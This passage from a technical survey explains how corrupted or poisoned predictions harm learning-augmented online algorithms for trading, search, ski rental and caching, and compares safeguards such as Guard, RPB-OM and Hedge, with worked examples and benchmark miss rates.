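Brittleness can do more harm when the seller can't split the sale. In one-max search, the seller sees prices one at a time and accepts only one, taking the last if no earlier price was good enough. For prices between 1 and 100, the baseline accepts the first price of at least 10, which gives a ratio of 10. The 2021 algorithm can instead achieve a consistency of 5 with a robustness of 20.

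Benomar and Perchet use only two prices to show that this version is brittle. Suppose the prices are 19.99 and then 1. With an exact forecast of 19.99, the algorithm's acceptance threshold is about 7.4, so the seller takes the first price. If the forecast is 20 instead, the threshold rises to 20, so the seller rejects 19.99 and gets 1. The baseline seller takes 19.99, so the damage and the net harm are both 18.99.

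Their remedy is to draw the threshold at random, in this case between about 7.4 and 20. The seller then accepts 19.99 with about 99.95% probability. But the guarantees for the average outcome are worse, with consistency of about 7.9 and robustness of about 31.6.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) notes that randomised one-max search is equivalent to one-way trading, with the probability of having sold corresponding to the fraction sold. The theorem of Elenter and colleagues therefore also applies to a randomised seller.

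In line search, the harmful errors are underestimates of the target's distance. A searcher looks for a target at an unknown distance to the left or right. The baseline alternates sides, doubling its distance at each turn, and walks at most 9 times the distance to the target. A Pareto-optimal algorithm that receives a predicted position can keep this bound of 9 and achieve a consistency of 3, meaning it walks at most 3 times the distance when the prediction is correct. It does this by placing one of its turns exactly at the predicted position. If the target is one step beyond that position, the searcher turns back just before reaching it, goes twice as far on the other side, and comes back. It then walks nearly 9 times the distance to the target.

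Benomar and Perchet fix this by making the searcher overshoot the predicted position by a random amount. In one setting, when the prediction is too short, the average ratio is at most 5 + 12η/x, where x is the true distance and η is the error. A 1% underestimate therefore gives an average ratio of at most 5.12, but the consistency worsens from 3 to 5.

A few searches are much longer than this average. With a 1% underestimate, the random overshoot is too short in about 2% of searches, and the searcher then still walks nearly 9 times the distance. Benomar and Perchet bound the average search and the worst possible one, but not the chance of a bad one. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of energy scheduling that takes risk into account, so there is some work on the question.

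Not every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle. In ski rental, Benomar and Perchet vary the purchase day for short forecasts and leave it unchanged for long ones. With b = 100 and λ = 1/2, buying on any day from 100 to 200 after a short forecast gives a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3. Buying on day 200 gives a bound of 1.5 + 1.5η/OPT, which is tighter than Kumar and colleagues' bound. Buying on day 150 gives 1.5 + 2η/OPT, and buying on day 100 gives no such bound.

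Even here, the smoothest rule has a higher average cost if the forecast falls on the correct side of b only with some probability. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that Pareto-optimal algorithms can have incomparable smoothness, so one may be better at some sizes of error and worse at others.

### One changed request in a cache

A small change to the traffic can also produce a very large prediction error. The leading caching algorithm for predicted return times (Wei, 2020) evicts the page predicted to return last. As a safeguard, it switches to a standard online algorithm whenever that algorithm has fewer total cache misses. *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* shows how changing a single request can eliminate everything Wei's algorithm gains from its predictions.

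Suppose a cache has three places. The expected requests are for pages 1, 2, 3, 1, followed by many rounds of 2, 3, 4. In the actual traffic, the fourth request is for page 2 instead of page 1, and nobody requests page 1 again. The predictor still predicts that page 1 will return at the fourth request. This is the earliest predicted return of any page, so the algorithm never evicts page 1. Pages 2, 3 and 4 must share the other two places, so every second request is a miss. A cache that held those three pages would have no misses.

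The misses accumulate until the safeguard switches to the standard algorithm. The sequence then ends with a stage designed to be hard for algorithms without predictions. The predictions for this stage are perfect, but the algorithm no longer uses them, so its ratio grows with the logarithm of the cache size, as it would with no predictor.

This doesn't violate any smoothness guarantee, because page 1 never returns, so the error in its predicted return time has no limit. But if the attacker's budget is the number of requests they can alter, this attack alters only one.

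The 2026 paper proposes predicting the variables of the dual problem, which are more stable. The dual is the companion problem that gave a lower bound on the optimum in the ski-rental analysis. For a cache, the dual variable w_t(a) is the lowest possible cost of serving all requests after time t, starting with the set of pages a in the cache. At each request, the algorithm chooses the cache contents that minimise the cost of the current step plus the predicted future cost. Its total cost is at most OPT + η. To calculate η, the paper compares each predicted future cost with the value implied by the next request and the next prediction, then adds up the spread of the differences.

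For the cache above, serving one extra request adds between 0 and 2 future misses, whatever the cache holds, because it takes at most one swap to fetch the page and one to undo the change. Replacing one request with another therefore changes the number of future misses by between −2 and 2. The spread of these changes across cache contents is at most 4, so the changed request makes the algorithm incur at most 4 more misses than the optimum, however long the traffic continues.

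This protects against altered traffic but not against altered dual values. An attacker who changes those can make η, and therefore the bound OPT + η, as large as they like, so the algorithm needs a separate safeguard to cap its cost. The predictor must also supply a value for every possible set of cache contents, and the number of sets grows very quickly. The paper's experiment on a related problem, with bicycle-hire data, used only ten locations. For general set cover, the paper proves that even exact dual values for the standard formulation don't improve the worst case.

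### When the error measure hides the damage

A large measured error can also be almost harmless. In an example from the same paper, 101 items cost 1 each, or 100.5 as a set. The set is cheaper for a buyer who needs all 101, but if the buyer needs only 100, it is cheaper to buy them separately, so the list of correct purchases changes completely. Yet a buyer who needs 100 and follows the old advice to buy the set pays only 0.5 too much.

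In other tasks, the cost rises with the error and then falls. *A Regression Approach to Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Anand, Ge and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the input can stop at any moment and the algorithm must always have a solution for the input so far. Ski rental with several kinds of pass is an example, and some scheduling and packing problems also fit with small changes. The paper's algorithm starts with low-cost solutions and then buys one slightly larger than the forecast requires.

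In one setting of that algorithm, the ratio stays at or below 1.5 when the forecast underestimates the optimal cost by up to 10%. For overestimates, the bound rises in proportion to the error and reaches 15 when the forecast is ten times too high. Beyond that it drops to 4, because the input ends before the algorithm makes its large purchase. An attacker who wants to do the most harm should therefore avoid the largest possible error.

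Average error can be misleading even when no single error is large. Anand and colleagues give an example in which the optimal cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and no strategy has an expected ratio below 1.25. If the two costs are instead 1 and 1 + δ for a small δ, and the more expensive solution can't reuse the cheaper one, then buying the more expensive solution at once has an expected ratio of 1 + δ/2. Buying the cheaper one first and the other only if necessary has an expected ratio of about 1.5. No algorithm can do better than 1 + δ/2, even if it is given the odds and can make random choices.

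A forecast halfway between the two costs has a squared error of q = δ²/4, and the expected ratio is then at least 1 + √q. With δ = 0.02, the squared error is 0.0001 but the expected excess cost is at least 0.01, a hundred times as large. A poisoner could therefore raise costs noticeably in stop-at-any-moment problems like this one while barely changing the average squared error. The calculation does not apply to caching or trading.

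Anand and colleagues respond by training the predictor on a loss that follows the competitive ratio. The expected ratio is then at most 1 + ε plus three times the expected loss, where ε is their algorithm's parameter. They illustrate this with a data centre where the goal is to limit the load on the busiest machine. In that setting, a wrong prediction about a user who submits only a few jobs does little harm.

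Conversely, errors do more damage when they affect whatever the system uses most. As Zhao and colleagues point out, neither the total error nor the largest single error shows how the errors in a cache are spread over its requests. In the sorted table from the first section, a prediction off by a thousand places leads to about 20 look-ups per search. This means about 20 look-ups a day for a record that users search for once a day, and about 20,000 for one they search for a thousand times a day.

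### What a small budget can buy

Against a brittle algorithm, an attacker can in principle cause a loss of almost the whole gap between consistency and robustness with an error too small to stand out. In practice, honest forecasts are usually a little wrong already, so an attack does less damage. In the trading example with the crash, suppose honest forecasts miss the peak of 60 by a few per cent, half of them too high and half too low. The trader earns only 15 when the forecast is too high and nearly 30 when it is too low, or about 22 on average. An attacker who raises every forecast slightly can bring this average down to 15. That is a loss of about 7, half of what it would be if the honest forecasts were exact.

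The attacker can push nearly all forecasts above the true peak without knowing where it will be, by raising each one by a little more than the predictor's usual error. This sets a practical minimum for the budget, because a much smaller shift changes the outcome only in the few cases where the uncorrupted forecast was already very close to the peak.

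## How can an algorithm stop following bad advice before it becomes expensive?

The skier and the trader decide in advance how far to trust the forecast, and neither can undo a purchase or a sale. A caching algorithm, however, makes a new decision at every miss, and it can reverse a wrong eviction with one more miss. It can therefore track how well the predictions have worked and stop following them once they have caused too many misses.

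Theorists study this as the paging problem, where the goal is to minimize cache misses. Belady's rule (1966) is optimal but requires knowing future requests, because it evicts the page whose next request is furthest away. LRU, the simplest standard policy without that knowledge, evicts the least recently used page. For a cache of k pages, its competitive ratio is k, the lowest a deterministic algorithm can have.

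Random evictions give much better worst-case ratios. Marker, an algorithm from 1991, divides the run into phases. It marks each requested page and, at a miss, evicts a random unmarked page. If a miss occurs when every cached page is marked, Marker erases the marks and starts a new phase. Its ratio is 2H_k − 1, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For a cache of 16 pages, H_k is about 3.4, so Marker's ratio is about 5.8, compared with 16 for LRU. More complicated algorithms such as Equitable and OnlineMin achieve H_k, the lowest ratio possible for a randomised algorithm.

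### One false prediction in a two-page cache

Suppose an empty cache with k = 2 receives requests for d and b, then 1,000 requests that alternate between a and b, starting with a. There are no more requests for d. When d arrives, the predictor wrongly predicts that the third request will also be for d. Every prediction about a and b is correct.

At the third request, the blind follower has to make room for page a, and it evicts b because d has the earlier predicted return. The next request is for b, so it is a miss, and the follower evicts a. Since d is never requested again, its predicted return is always the earliest in the cache and the follower never evicts it. All 1,002 requests are misses. The optimum and LRU both evict d at the third request and have only 3 misses in total.

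*Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar two-page example to prove that blindly following predictions has no finite robustness. The adversary can make the request sequence arbitrarily long without increasing the optimal algorithm's number of cache misses.

### Switching to LRU

Wei's 2020 algorithm simulates both the follower and a standard algorithm, and manages the real cache using whichever has had fewer misses so far. The deterministic version uses LRU as the standard algorithm.

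In the two-page example, both policies have 3 misses after the third request. The fourth request is a miss only for the follower, so the algorithm switches to LRU. The real cache now holds d and b, while LRU's simulated cache holds a and b, so the next request, for a, is also a miss. This time the algorithm evicts d. Every later request is a hit, and the total is 5 misses instead of 1,002.

*Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, describes safeguards like this one as budgets. The designer picks a standard algorithm as the reference. The learning-augmented algorithm may act on a prediction only if it has enough budget left, and its budget grows when its results compare well with the reference. Under Wei's rule, the algorithm gains a unit at each step where the follower's total is below LRU's, and uses it up by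 following the prediction.

The algorithm has at most about twice as many misses as LRU. LRU has a competitive ratio of k, so the robustness is 2k. The consistency is 2, so even with exact predictions the guarantee allows twice the optimal number of misses.

### Budgets for each new page

Counting all misses since the start is a slow way to detect bad advice. LRU may itself be doing far worse than the optimum, so the follower can make many errors before it falls behind LRU. Two other algorithms react sooner because they build on Marker's phases. Within a phase, a request for a page that was not in the cache when the phase began can start a chain of evictions. The new page evicts page x, a later request for x evicts page y, and so on.

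Each new page starts a chain of evictions. PredictiveMarker, which Lykouris and Vassilvitskii proposed in 2018, follows predictions until the chain is longer than H_k, then evicts at random. Bad predictions can therefore cause about H_k misses per chain before random eviction begins, and the robustness is 4H_k, about twice Marker's ratio. LMarker, from 2020, follows only one prediction per chain. This lowers the robustness to 2H_k + 4, but the algorithm ignores most predictions, including good ones.

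Neither algorithm matches the optimum, even when the predictions are exact. Marker's rule keeps every requested page in the cache until the phase ends, but the best page to evict is sometimes one that has just had its last request.

Guard, a method from Chen and colleagues (2025), applies this protection only after there is evidence of an error. A caching algorithm has made an error if it evicts page x, keeps page y, and then receives a request for x before any request for y. Evicting y instead would have avoided a miss, so an optimal algorithm never does this.

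At the start of each phase, Guard labels every page in the cache as old. A page loses this label when it is requested or evicted, and the next phase starts at the first miss after no old pages remain.

- If the requested page has not been evicted earlier in the phase, Guard follows the prediction, choosing among the unprotected pages.
- If the page was evicted earlier in the phase, Guard evicts a random page from the list and protects the returning page until the phase ends.

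In the two-page example, the third request starts a phase with d and b on the list. Guard follows the prediction and evicts b. When b returns at the fourth request, d is the only page left on the list, so Guard evicts d and protects b. Guard has 4 misses in total.

The algorithm allows one prediction-based eviction for each new page. If the prediction is wrong, that eviction may remove the page needed soonest. The algorithm then evicts pages at random, which adds at most H_(k−1) evictions on average, because each random eviction is as likely to remove a page needed late in the phase as one needed early. A new page therefore leads to at most H_(k−1) + 1 evictions on average.

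The optimum must have at least one miss for every two new pages. It may already hold some of them when the phase starts, but then it lacks other pages that were requested in the previous phase, and it incurred misses for those. Multiplying the two bounds gives a robustness of 2H_(k−1) + 2. Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a sequence that reaches this ratio, so the bound can't be improved. With exact predictions, no evicted page returns while an old page is still waiting, so Guard never intervenes and the consistency is 1.

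### A budget tied to the optimum's uncertainty

Chen and colleagues (2026) remove the factor of 2 in front of the harmonic number. Marker-style protection can't remove it, so their algorithm, RPB-OM (for "relative prediction budget" and "OnlineMin"), uses OnlineMin as its reference.

OnlineMin tracks which pages an optimal cache could contain, using only the requests so far. After the requests d, b, a in the example, an optimal algorithm has had 3 misses and holds a together with either d or b. Page a is therefore certain to be in an optimal cache, while d and b are uncertain. A request for any other page adds a miss to the optimal total too, because no optimal cache contains that page. A request for an uncertain page adds nothing to the optimal total, so if the online algorithm misses on it, that is a miss the optimal algorithm avoids.

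RPB-OM uses this distinction to decide when to trust the predictor.

- At a miss that also costs the optimum, it follows the prediction and sets its budget to a small constant τ, such as 1.
- At any other miss, it works out which pages it can evict while keeping a cache that an optimal algorithm might hold. If the budget is above zero, it spends one unit and lets the prediction choose among them. If the budget is zero, it uses OnlineMin's random priorities.

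In the example, the optimal algorithm also misses on the third request, so RPB-OM follows the prediction and evicts b. The request for b then shows that an optimal cache must hold a and b, so RPB-OM can evict only d, regardless of the prediction for d. The total is again 4 misses.

The algorithm can also earn budget between these resets. In a cache of 16 pages, a miss that costs the optimum leaves 15 places whose contents in the optimal cache are uncertain. Each request for an uncertain page settles one place. If RPB-OM gets through enough of these requests without a miss that only 4 uncertain places remain, it earns one unit at its next miss. Over the same requests, OnlineMin would have expected at least 1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/6 misses, or about 1.1. RPB-OM had none, so it can afford one more bad prediction without falling behind. In general, if Y places were uncertain after the last miss and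 U are uncertain now, it earns a unit when

U ≤ (Y + 2)/e − 2.

The consistency is 1, and the robustness is H_k plus a constant. For each miss of the optimum, the proof gives H_k + 1 + τ, where H_k comes from OnlineMin's competitive ratio, 1 from the possible difference between the two caches, and τ from the fresh budget.

The table compares the guarantees, with τ = 1 for RPB-OM.

| Algorithm | Consistency | Robustness | Robustness, k = 16 | Robustness, k = 1,000 |
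|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower (2018) | 1 | none | none | none |
| Switch to LRU (2020) | 2 | 2k | 32 | 2,000 |
| PredictiveMarker (2018) | 2 | 4H_k | 13.5 | 29.9 |
| LMarker (2020) | 4 | 2H_k + 4 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| Guard (2025) | 1 | 2H_(k−1) + 2 | 8.6 | 17.0 |
| RPB-OM (2026) | 1 | H_k + 2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Chen and colleagues (2026) give 2H_k plus a constant as the best earlier result, but Wei's 2020 algorithm, which also combines the blind follower with Equitable, already had a leading ratio close to H_k. According to the comparison in the Guard paper, its ratio is (1 + γ)H_k for any γ between 0 and 1/4, plus a one-off term of order k/γ misses, and its consistency is 1 + γ. With k = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the one-off term is of the order of 10,000 misses, which may outweigh the rest in a short run. The algorithm also needs time of order k² per request. RPB-OM improves on it by having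 exact consistency, no such one-off term and a running time of order log k per request.

### Earning trust and then misleading

An attacker who knows about the safeguard could leave the predictions alone for a while and corrupt them later. This works against Wei's rule, but the damage is limited. Suppose that after a long stretch of uncorrupted predictions, the follower has had 10,000 misses and LRU would have had 14,000. The attacker then corrupts the predictions while the traffic settles into a pattern like the alternating a and b, which LRU handles with almost no misses. The algorithm keeps following the predictor until the two totals are equal, so the attacker causes about 4,000 misses in a stretch where the optimum has hardly any.

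The guarantee still holds because it covers the whole run. The final total is about 14,000, roughly the same as LRU's, so the damage is about 4,000 and the net harm is close to zero. The attacker can erase everything the honest predictions had saved, but not much more. An operator who looked only at the last hour would see a far worse ratio than the theorem seems to allow. The simulated comparison also continues after the switch, so the algorithm can follow the predictor again if it regains the lead.

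Past accuracy gives a predictor much less leeway under the other two rules. Guard allows one prediction-based eviction for each new page in a phase, however accurate the predictor was earlier. RPB-OM resets its budget to τ at every miss that increases the optimal cost and uses any extra unit as soon as it gains it, so the budget never builds up, even if an attacker waits through a million requests with honest predictions before starting.

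Chen and colleagues (2026) also describe a variant of RPB-OM that saves credit across resets. Each hit adds 1/(U + 1) to a running total, and each full point allows one more prediction-based eviction. Their argument for the same robustness bound matches this credit against OnlineMin's expected misses. But the rule as printed gives credit for every hit, including repeated requests for a page that is certain to be in the optimal cache. OnlineMin can't miss on those requests either, so there are no expected misses to match the credit they earn. The guarantee seems to need a rule that ignores such repeats, since otherwise anyone able to send requests could build up credit by requesting the same page repeatedly.

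### What the bounds leave out

All three safeguards depend on quick feedback. Guard detects a bad eviction only when the evicted page is requested again, and Wei's rule reacts only after misses add up. Neither measures the actual error, because the true return time of d in the example never arrives. Zhao and colleagues point out that an error revealed after a decision can support later analysis or retraining but can't guide the decision itself. If a system reported its misses in batches of 10,000 requests, an algorithm following the predictions in the two-page pattern could miss on every request in a batch before any rule reacted.

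These methods also depend on decisions being easy to reverse. Every step of the budget argument assumes that one miss brings an evicted page back. The same bookkeeping wouldn't help a trader who has already sold everything and can't undo the sale.

Even in a cache, switching policies can add misses. When an algorithm switches, its cache may differ from the new policy's in up to k pages, and it may have to reload them one miss at a time. Zhao and colleagues stress that a valid theorem about switching has to count these misses. They are why the switch to LRU had 5 misses in the two-page example, one more than Guard. A designer can't take the better of two ratios and assume that moving between the algorithms adds no misses.

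The randomised bounds are also averages, and they assume an oblivious adversary, who chooses the requests without seeing the algorithm's random choices. An adversary who could see the cache could force a miss every time by requesting a page that isn't in it. With k + 1 pages, the optimum would miss at most about once in every k requests, so no algorithm could achieve a ratio better than about k. The bound of 2k for switching to LRU is much weaker, but it still holds against such an adversary because it doesn't depend on random choices.

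Guard adds only a constant amount of work per request, but Zhao and colleagues note that this excludes the work of running the predictor, which isn't included in the competitive ratio either. Skipping the predictor would save time, but Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a consistency of 1 requires a prediction at every request on which the optimal algorithm misses, because any eviction made without one might remove the next page requested. An attacker who slows the predictor therefore adds a delay to each of those misses without changing the number of misses.

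Detecting errors can be slow too. In 2024, Sadek and Eliáš published the first algorithm to combine a consistency of 1 with a robustness of order log k. At each miss, it recalculates the optimal solution for all the requests so far, which makes its total running time grow with the square of the number of requests.

### Tests on program traces and noisy forecasts

Both papers by Chen and colleagues test their algorithms on memory traces from 13 programs in the SPEC CPU2006 benchmark, with a 2 MB cache divided into 2,048 sets of 16 lines. Each set works as a separate cache with k = 16. The predictions come from two simple statistical models, POPU and PLECO. POPU assumes that a page that received a share p of past requests will be requested again after 1/p steps. PLECO estimates the probability p that a page will be requested and also predicts its return after 1/p steps. These predictions were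 not deliberately corrupted, but they are often inaccurate enough to show the effect of a safeguard.

The next table gives miss rates with PLECO, calculated from the hit rates in Chen and colleagues (2026). RPB-OM again uses τ = 1.

| Trace | Optimum | LRU | OnlineMin | Blind follower | Switch to LRU | RPB-OM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcf | 55.4% | 72.9% | 80.9% | 90.9% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| bzip | 19.2% | 36.2% | 38.9% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 38.4% |
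| xalanc | 43.1% | 54.9% | 63.1% | 71.3% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| sph3 | 25.3% | 87.3% | 51.3% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 27.8% |
| Mean of all 13 | 65.4% | 85.7% | 83.7% | 84.1% | 79.5% | 77.3% |

On average, the blind follower has slightly fewer misses than LRU, but it has more on 6 of the 13 traces, by as much as 18 percentage points on mcf. On sph3 it has far fewer, because LRU performs poorly on that program.

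The switch to LRU has the weakest finite guarantee in the earlier table, but it avoids harm most reliably here. It is at most about 1.5 points worse than LRU on any trace, and it keeps nearly all of the follower's gain on sph3. RPB-OM has the best average, but it has more misses than LRU on 4 traces, by about 5 points on xalanc. Its theorem allows this because it bounds the ratio to the optimum through OnlineMin, not the ratio to LRU. On xalanc, OnlineMin does worse than LRU, and RPB-OM falls between them. An algorithm with a low robust ratio can therefore still do worse than LRU, so a direct comparison with LRU may be more useful to an operator who would otherwise run it.

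A tighter bound didn't clearly reduce misses either. With PLECO, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that Guard's average cost was 1.226 times the optimum, compared with 1.249 for RPB-OM in the later paper. With POPU, the ratio was 1.203 for Guard and 1.213 for RPB-OM with τ = 4. These results come from separate runs, and the 2026 tests didn't include Guard, so the small differences may not mean much.

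Guard also improved LRB, a learned policy designed for practical use in content delivery networks. LRB predicts which pages an optimal cache would evict before their next request. On the same 13 traces, Guard lowered LRB's average cost from 1.281 to 1.171 times the optimum.

To study larger errors, Chen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the true return times. They used two datasets, check-ins from the social network BrightKite and trips from the CitiBike hire scheme, with k = 1,000. As the noise parameter increased from 5 to 50, RPB-OM's miss rate with τ = 1 rose from 18.1% to 22.2% on BrightKite and from 43.9% to 65.0% on CitiBike. The reported cost ratios imply that the optimum's miss rates are about 16% and 35%.

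Trusting the predictions more did no harm in these tests. At the highest noise level on CitiBike, raising τ from 1 to 10 lowered the miss rate from 65.0% to 60.0%, and raising it to 1,000 left it at about 60%. The proven bound at τ = 1,000 is above 1,000, which is no better than LRU's. But the noise hit pages at random and could only make their predicted return times later. An attacker would make the page needed next look like the last to return. Neither paper tests errors chosen this way.

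## What if only some predictions, or some predictors, are corrupted?

Consistency describes performance when predictions are exact, and robustness describes it when they are arbitrarily bad, but many attackers can corrupt only some predictions. Someone who tampers with a network link may alter one message in ten, and someone who poisons one supplier's model leaves the other suppliers' models intact. The loss then depends on how often bad predictions arrive and whether the attacker can choose which ones to corrupt.

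### Bad suggestions at random steps

In Dallot and colleagues' model, called online algorithms with unreliable guidance, every request comes with a suggested action, such as a page to evict. Independently for each request, the suggestion comes from a helpful guide with probability 1 − β and from an adversary with probability β. Both know the whole input, and the guide also knows the algorithm's actions so far. The algorithm receives only the suggestion, without β or the source. In the formal definition, the adversary's suggestions are fixed in advance, so they can't depend on the algorithm's random choices.

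Dallot and colleagues give a general way to add suggestions to a standard randomised algorithm. If the suggestion is an action the standard algorithm might have picked, the new algorithm follows it with a fixed probability, written here as 1 − λ so that a smaller λ again means more trust. Otherwise it makes the standard random choice. Unlike the ski-rental mixture, this method makes a new random draw at every request, and a bad suggestion can't lead to an action the standard algorithm would never pick.

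For caching, the standard algorithm is Marker, so a suggestion counts only if it names an unmarked page. Apart from a one-off term of 2k misses, the ratio is at most

min{ 2/((1 − λ)(1 − β)), 2H_k/(1 − (1 − λ)β), k }.

The first term comes from the chains of evictions described earlier. A chain ends when the algorithm evicts a page that nobody requests again in the same phase. At each step, the algorithm follows a good suggestion with probability (1 − λ)(1 − β), so the average chain has at most 1/((1 − λ)(1 − β)) evictions. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in Guard's bound.

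Dallot and colleagues apply the method to two other problems. In a uniform metrical task system, the algorithm is always in one of n states, the cost of each task depends on the state, and every move between states costs 1. In online bipartite matching, nodes such as advertising slots arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must match each to a free partner or leave it unmatched. The matching ratio is the guaranteed share of the best possible number of matches, so higher is better. The table gives the guarantees for λ = 1/2.

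| Task | Standard algorithm, no advice | β = 0 | β = 1/4 | β = 1/2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching, k = 1,000 | 14.0 | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 29.9 |
| Uniform task system, n = 1,000 | 15.0 | 6 | 7.3 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Bipartite matching | 0.632 | 0.787 | 0.689 | 0.590 | 0.5 |

The benefit of the suggestions is smaller when measured against H_k, the best ratio without advice. For a cache of 1,000 pages, the guarantee beats H_k only while fewer than about 47% of the suggestions are bad. For a cache of 16 pages, the guarantee is worse than H_k even if every suggestion is good. In matching, the suggestions stop improving the guarantee once about 39% of them are bad. Changing λ moves this threshold only between about 37% and 42%.

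The bounds hold on every stretch of the input, compared with an optimum that starts the stretch in the same state as the algorithm. The guarantee for a stretch depends only on how many suggestions in it are bad, so an attacker gains nothing by first leaving the suggestions alone for a month.

The independent coin tosses are harder to defend as a model of an attack, and Dallot and colleagues list them as a limitation. Suggestions matter only at misses. If 2% of requests are misses, even under attack, an attacker can corrupt every suggestion that affects an eviction by altering only 2% of all suggestions. The bound on the ratio is then 29.9, rather than the 4.1 that the formula gives for β = 0.02.

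### Missing advice and random errors

Advice that fails to arrive does less harm than hostile advice. In an earlier model, from *Online Algorithms with Randomly Infused Advice* (Emek, Gil and colleagues, 2023), an oracle tries to replace the algorithm's random bits with advice at each step. It succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the bits stay random. Marker then has a competitive ratio of at most min{2H_k, 2/p}. With k = 1,000 and no working advice, this bound is 15.0, half the bound of 29.9 for an algorithm that follows hostile suggestions half the time.

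*Augmenting Online Algorithms with ε-Accurate Predictions* (Gupta, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each prediction is independently correct with probability at least ε, which corresponds to 1 − β. The algorithm doesn't know ε. The paper focuses on small ε, where most predictions are wrong.

Their simplest caching algorithm evicts the page the prediction names, and reloads the previous phase's pages when a new phase starts. Its competitive ratio is of order 1/ε, for the same reason as in the chain argument above. This holds even if an adversary chooses the wrong predictions in response to the algorithm's behaviour, as long as the adversary can't tell when a correct prediction will replace a wrong one.

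A second algorithm waits until two predictions have named the same page before evicting it, and otherwise relies mainly on random marking. This lowers the ratio to order log(1/ε), which at ε = 0.01 is about 5 instead of 100, ignoring constants. But the proof assumes that wrong predictions are spread almost evenly over the cache, so that they rarely name the same useful page twice. An attacker can name the same page twice, so the large improvement applies to noise but not to tampering.

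Emek and colleagues prove that a caching algorithm can't have a ratio below min{H_k, 1/p} if it can't remember earlier advice and changes the cache only at a miss. This result doesn't contradict their bound, because the two-prediction rule counts earlier predictions and can evict a page before a miss.

For online covering problems such as set cover, Gupta and colleagues prove that the best achievable ratio is of order 1/ε. In this setting, a wrong prediction can be any valid way of meeting the current request.

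The frequency and size of errors are separate measures of corruption. The attacker who raised every trading forecast by a fraction of a per cent left none exactly right, so ε was 0 even though the errors were tiny. A predictor that is exact 99% of the time can still have an enormous total error because of the other 1%.

### The break-even frequency

In ski rental there is only one forecast per season, so its owner has to weigh good seasons against bad ones. Suppose corruption strikes a fraction q of many independent instances, and the forecasts for the others are exact. Let c be the consistency, r the robustness and α the ratio of the advice-free baseline. The average ratio is at most (1 − q)c + qr, so following advice has the better guarantee while

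(1 − q)c + qr < α, or equivalently q < (α − c)/(r − c).

For the capped skier at λ = 1/2, where c = 1.5 and r = 3, and a baseline of α = 2, q must be below 0.5/1.5, or one third. In general, the threshold for this rule is λ/(1 + λ). It falls to one fifth at λ = 1/4 and one eleventh at λ = 1/10, so corruption must be rarer when the skier trusts the forecast more.

A skier who knew q could minimize the average guarantee by choosing λ = √(q/(1 − q)), which gives 1 + 2√(q(1 − q)). If one forecast in ten is corrupted, λ is 1/3 and the average guarantee is 1.6. This minimum is below the baseline's 2 for any q below one half.

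This calculation compares guarantees rather than actual costs. In the 250-day season described earlier, the skier paid 149 with the honest forecast, 299 with the corrupted one and 199 with none, so actual costs also break even when one third of forecasts are corrupted. In 150-day seasons, the skier saves money even if every forecast is corrupted. In 50-day seasons, the honest forecast saves nothing, so any corruption that triggers a purchase makes following the forecasts more expensive than having none.

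Ordinary errors in the uncorrupted predictions lower the threshold for q. If those predictions are off by 10% of the optimum, the smoothness bound is 1.7 instead of 1.5, and q must be below 0.23. For a brittle algorithm, a tiny error in an uncorrupted prediction can raise c almost to r, and following the advice may then have no guaranteed advantage at any q.

An attacker may also target the expensive instances. For example, eight seasons might last 10 days and two might last 250. Corrupting only the forecasts for the two long seasons affects 20% of the seasons, which is below the threshold, but the skier pays 678 in total, compared with the baseline skier's 478. To bound the total cost, q has to be the corrupted instances' share of the total optimal cost, which here is 200 out of 280, or 71%.

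### Taking the median of three

With three forecasts, the skier can use the median. If the two honest forecasts are 140 and 160 days, the median lies between them whatever the third one is, so its error is no larger than the worse of the two honest errors. By contrast, a third forecast of 3,000 days would raise the average to 1,100. In general, the median of 2f + 1 forecasts stays within the range of the honest ones if at most f are corrupted.

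The attacker can still move the median anywhere between the two honest forecasts. If those are 95 and 110 and skis cost 100, the third forecast can put the median on either side of 100 and so determine whether the skier expects a season long enough to justify buying. The median limits the prediction error, but the algorithm still has to limit how much the remaining error adds to the skier's cost.

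The guarantee also depends on counting corrupted predictors correctly. If three models are trained on the same records, one set of poisoned entries can corrupt all three with the same false pattern, and the median is then as wrong as any of them. Using three different kinds of model doesn't prevent this if each can learn the pattern. Training each model on a separate third of the records helps if the attacker can poison only one third, but each model then has less data and may make larger errors even without an attack.

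### Reweighting predictors by past loss

The median works only if a majority of the predictors are honest. Hedge, a standard method in online learning, can work with a single good predictor, but it requires feedback on how well each one did. It starts with equal weights on all predictors. In each round it picks a predictor with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−ρ · loss), where ρ is a small constant and the loss, between 0 and 1, is that predictor's for the round.

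Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. With N predictors, T rounds and a suitable ρ, Hedge's expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). For three predictors and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 74, or less than 0.01 per round. The corresponding ρ is about 0.03, so after 100 rounds a predictor with a loss of 1 in every round has about 5% of the weight of a perfect one.

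Low regret in prediction error doesn't guarantee that the algorithm performs well. In the earlier example of a peak of 60 followed by a crash, the currency trader earned 28.7 with a forecast of 55 but only 15.0 with a forecast of 60.01. If two predictors made these forecasts every day, prices followed the same path, and the loss were the size of the forecast error, Hedge would shift nearly all its weight to the predictor that forecast 60.01. Its regret would be low, but the trader would earn about half as much as with the less accurate forecast of 55.

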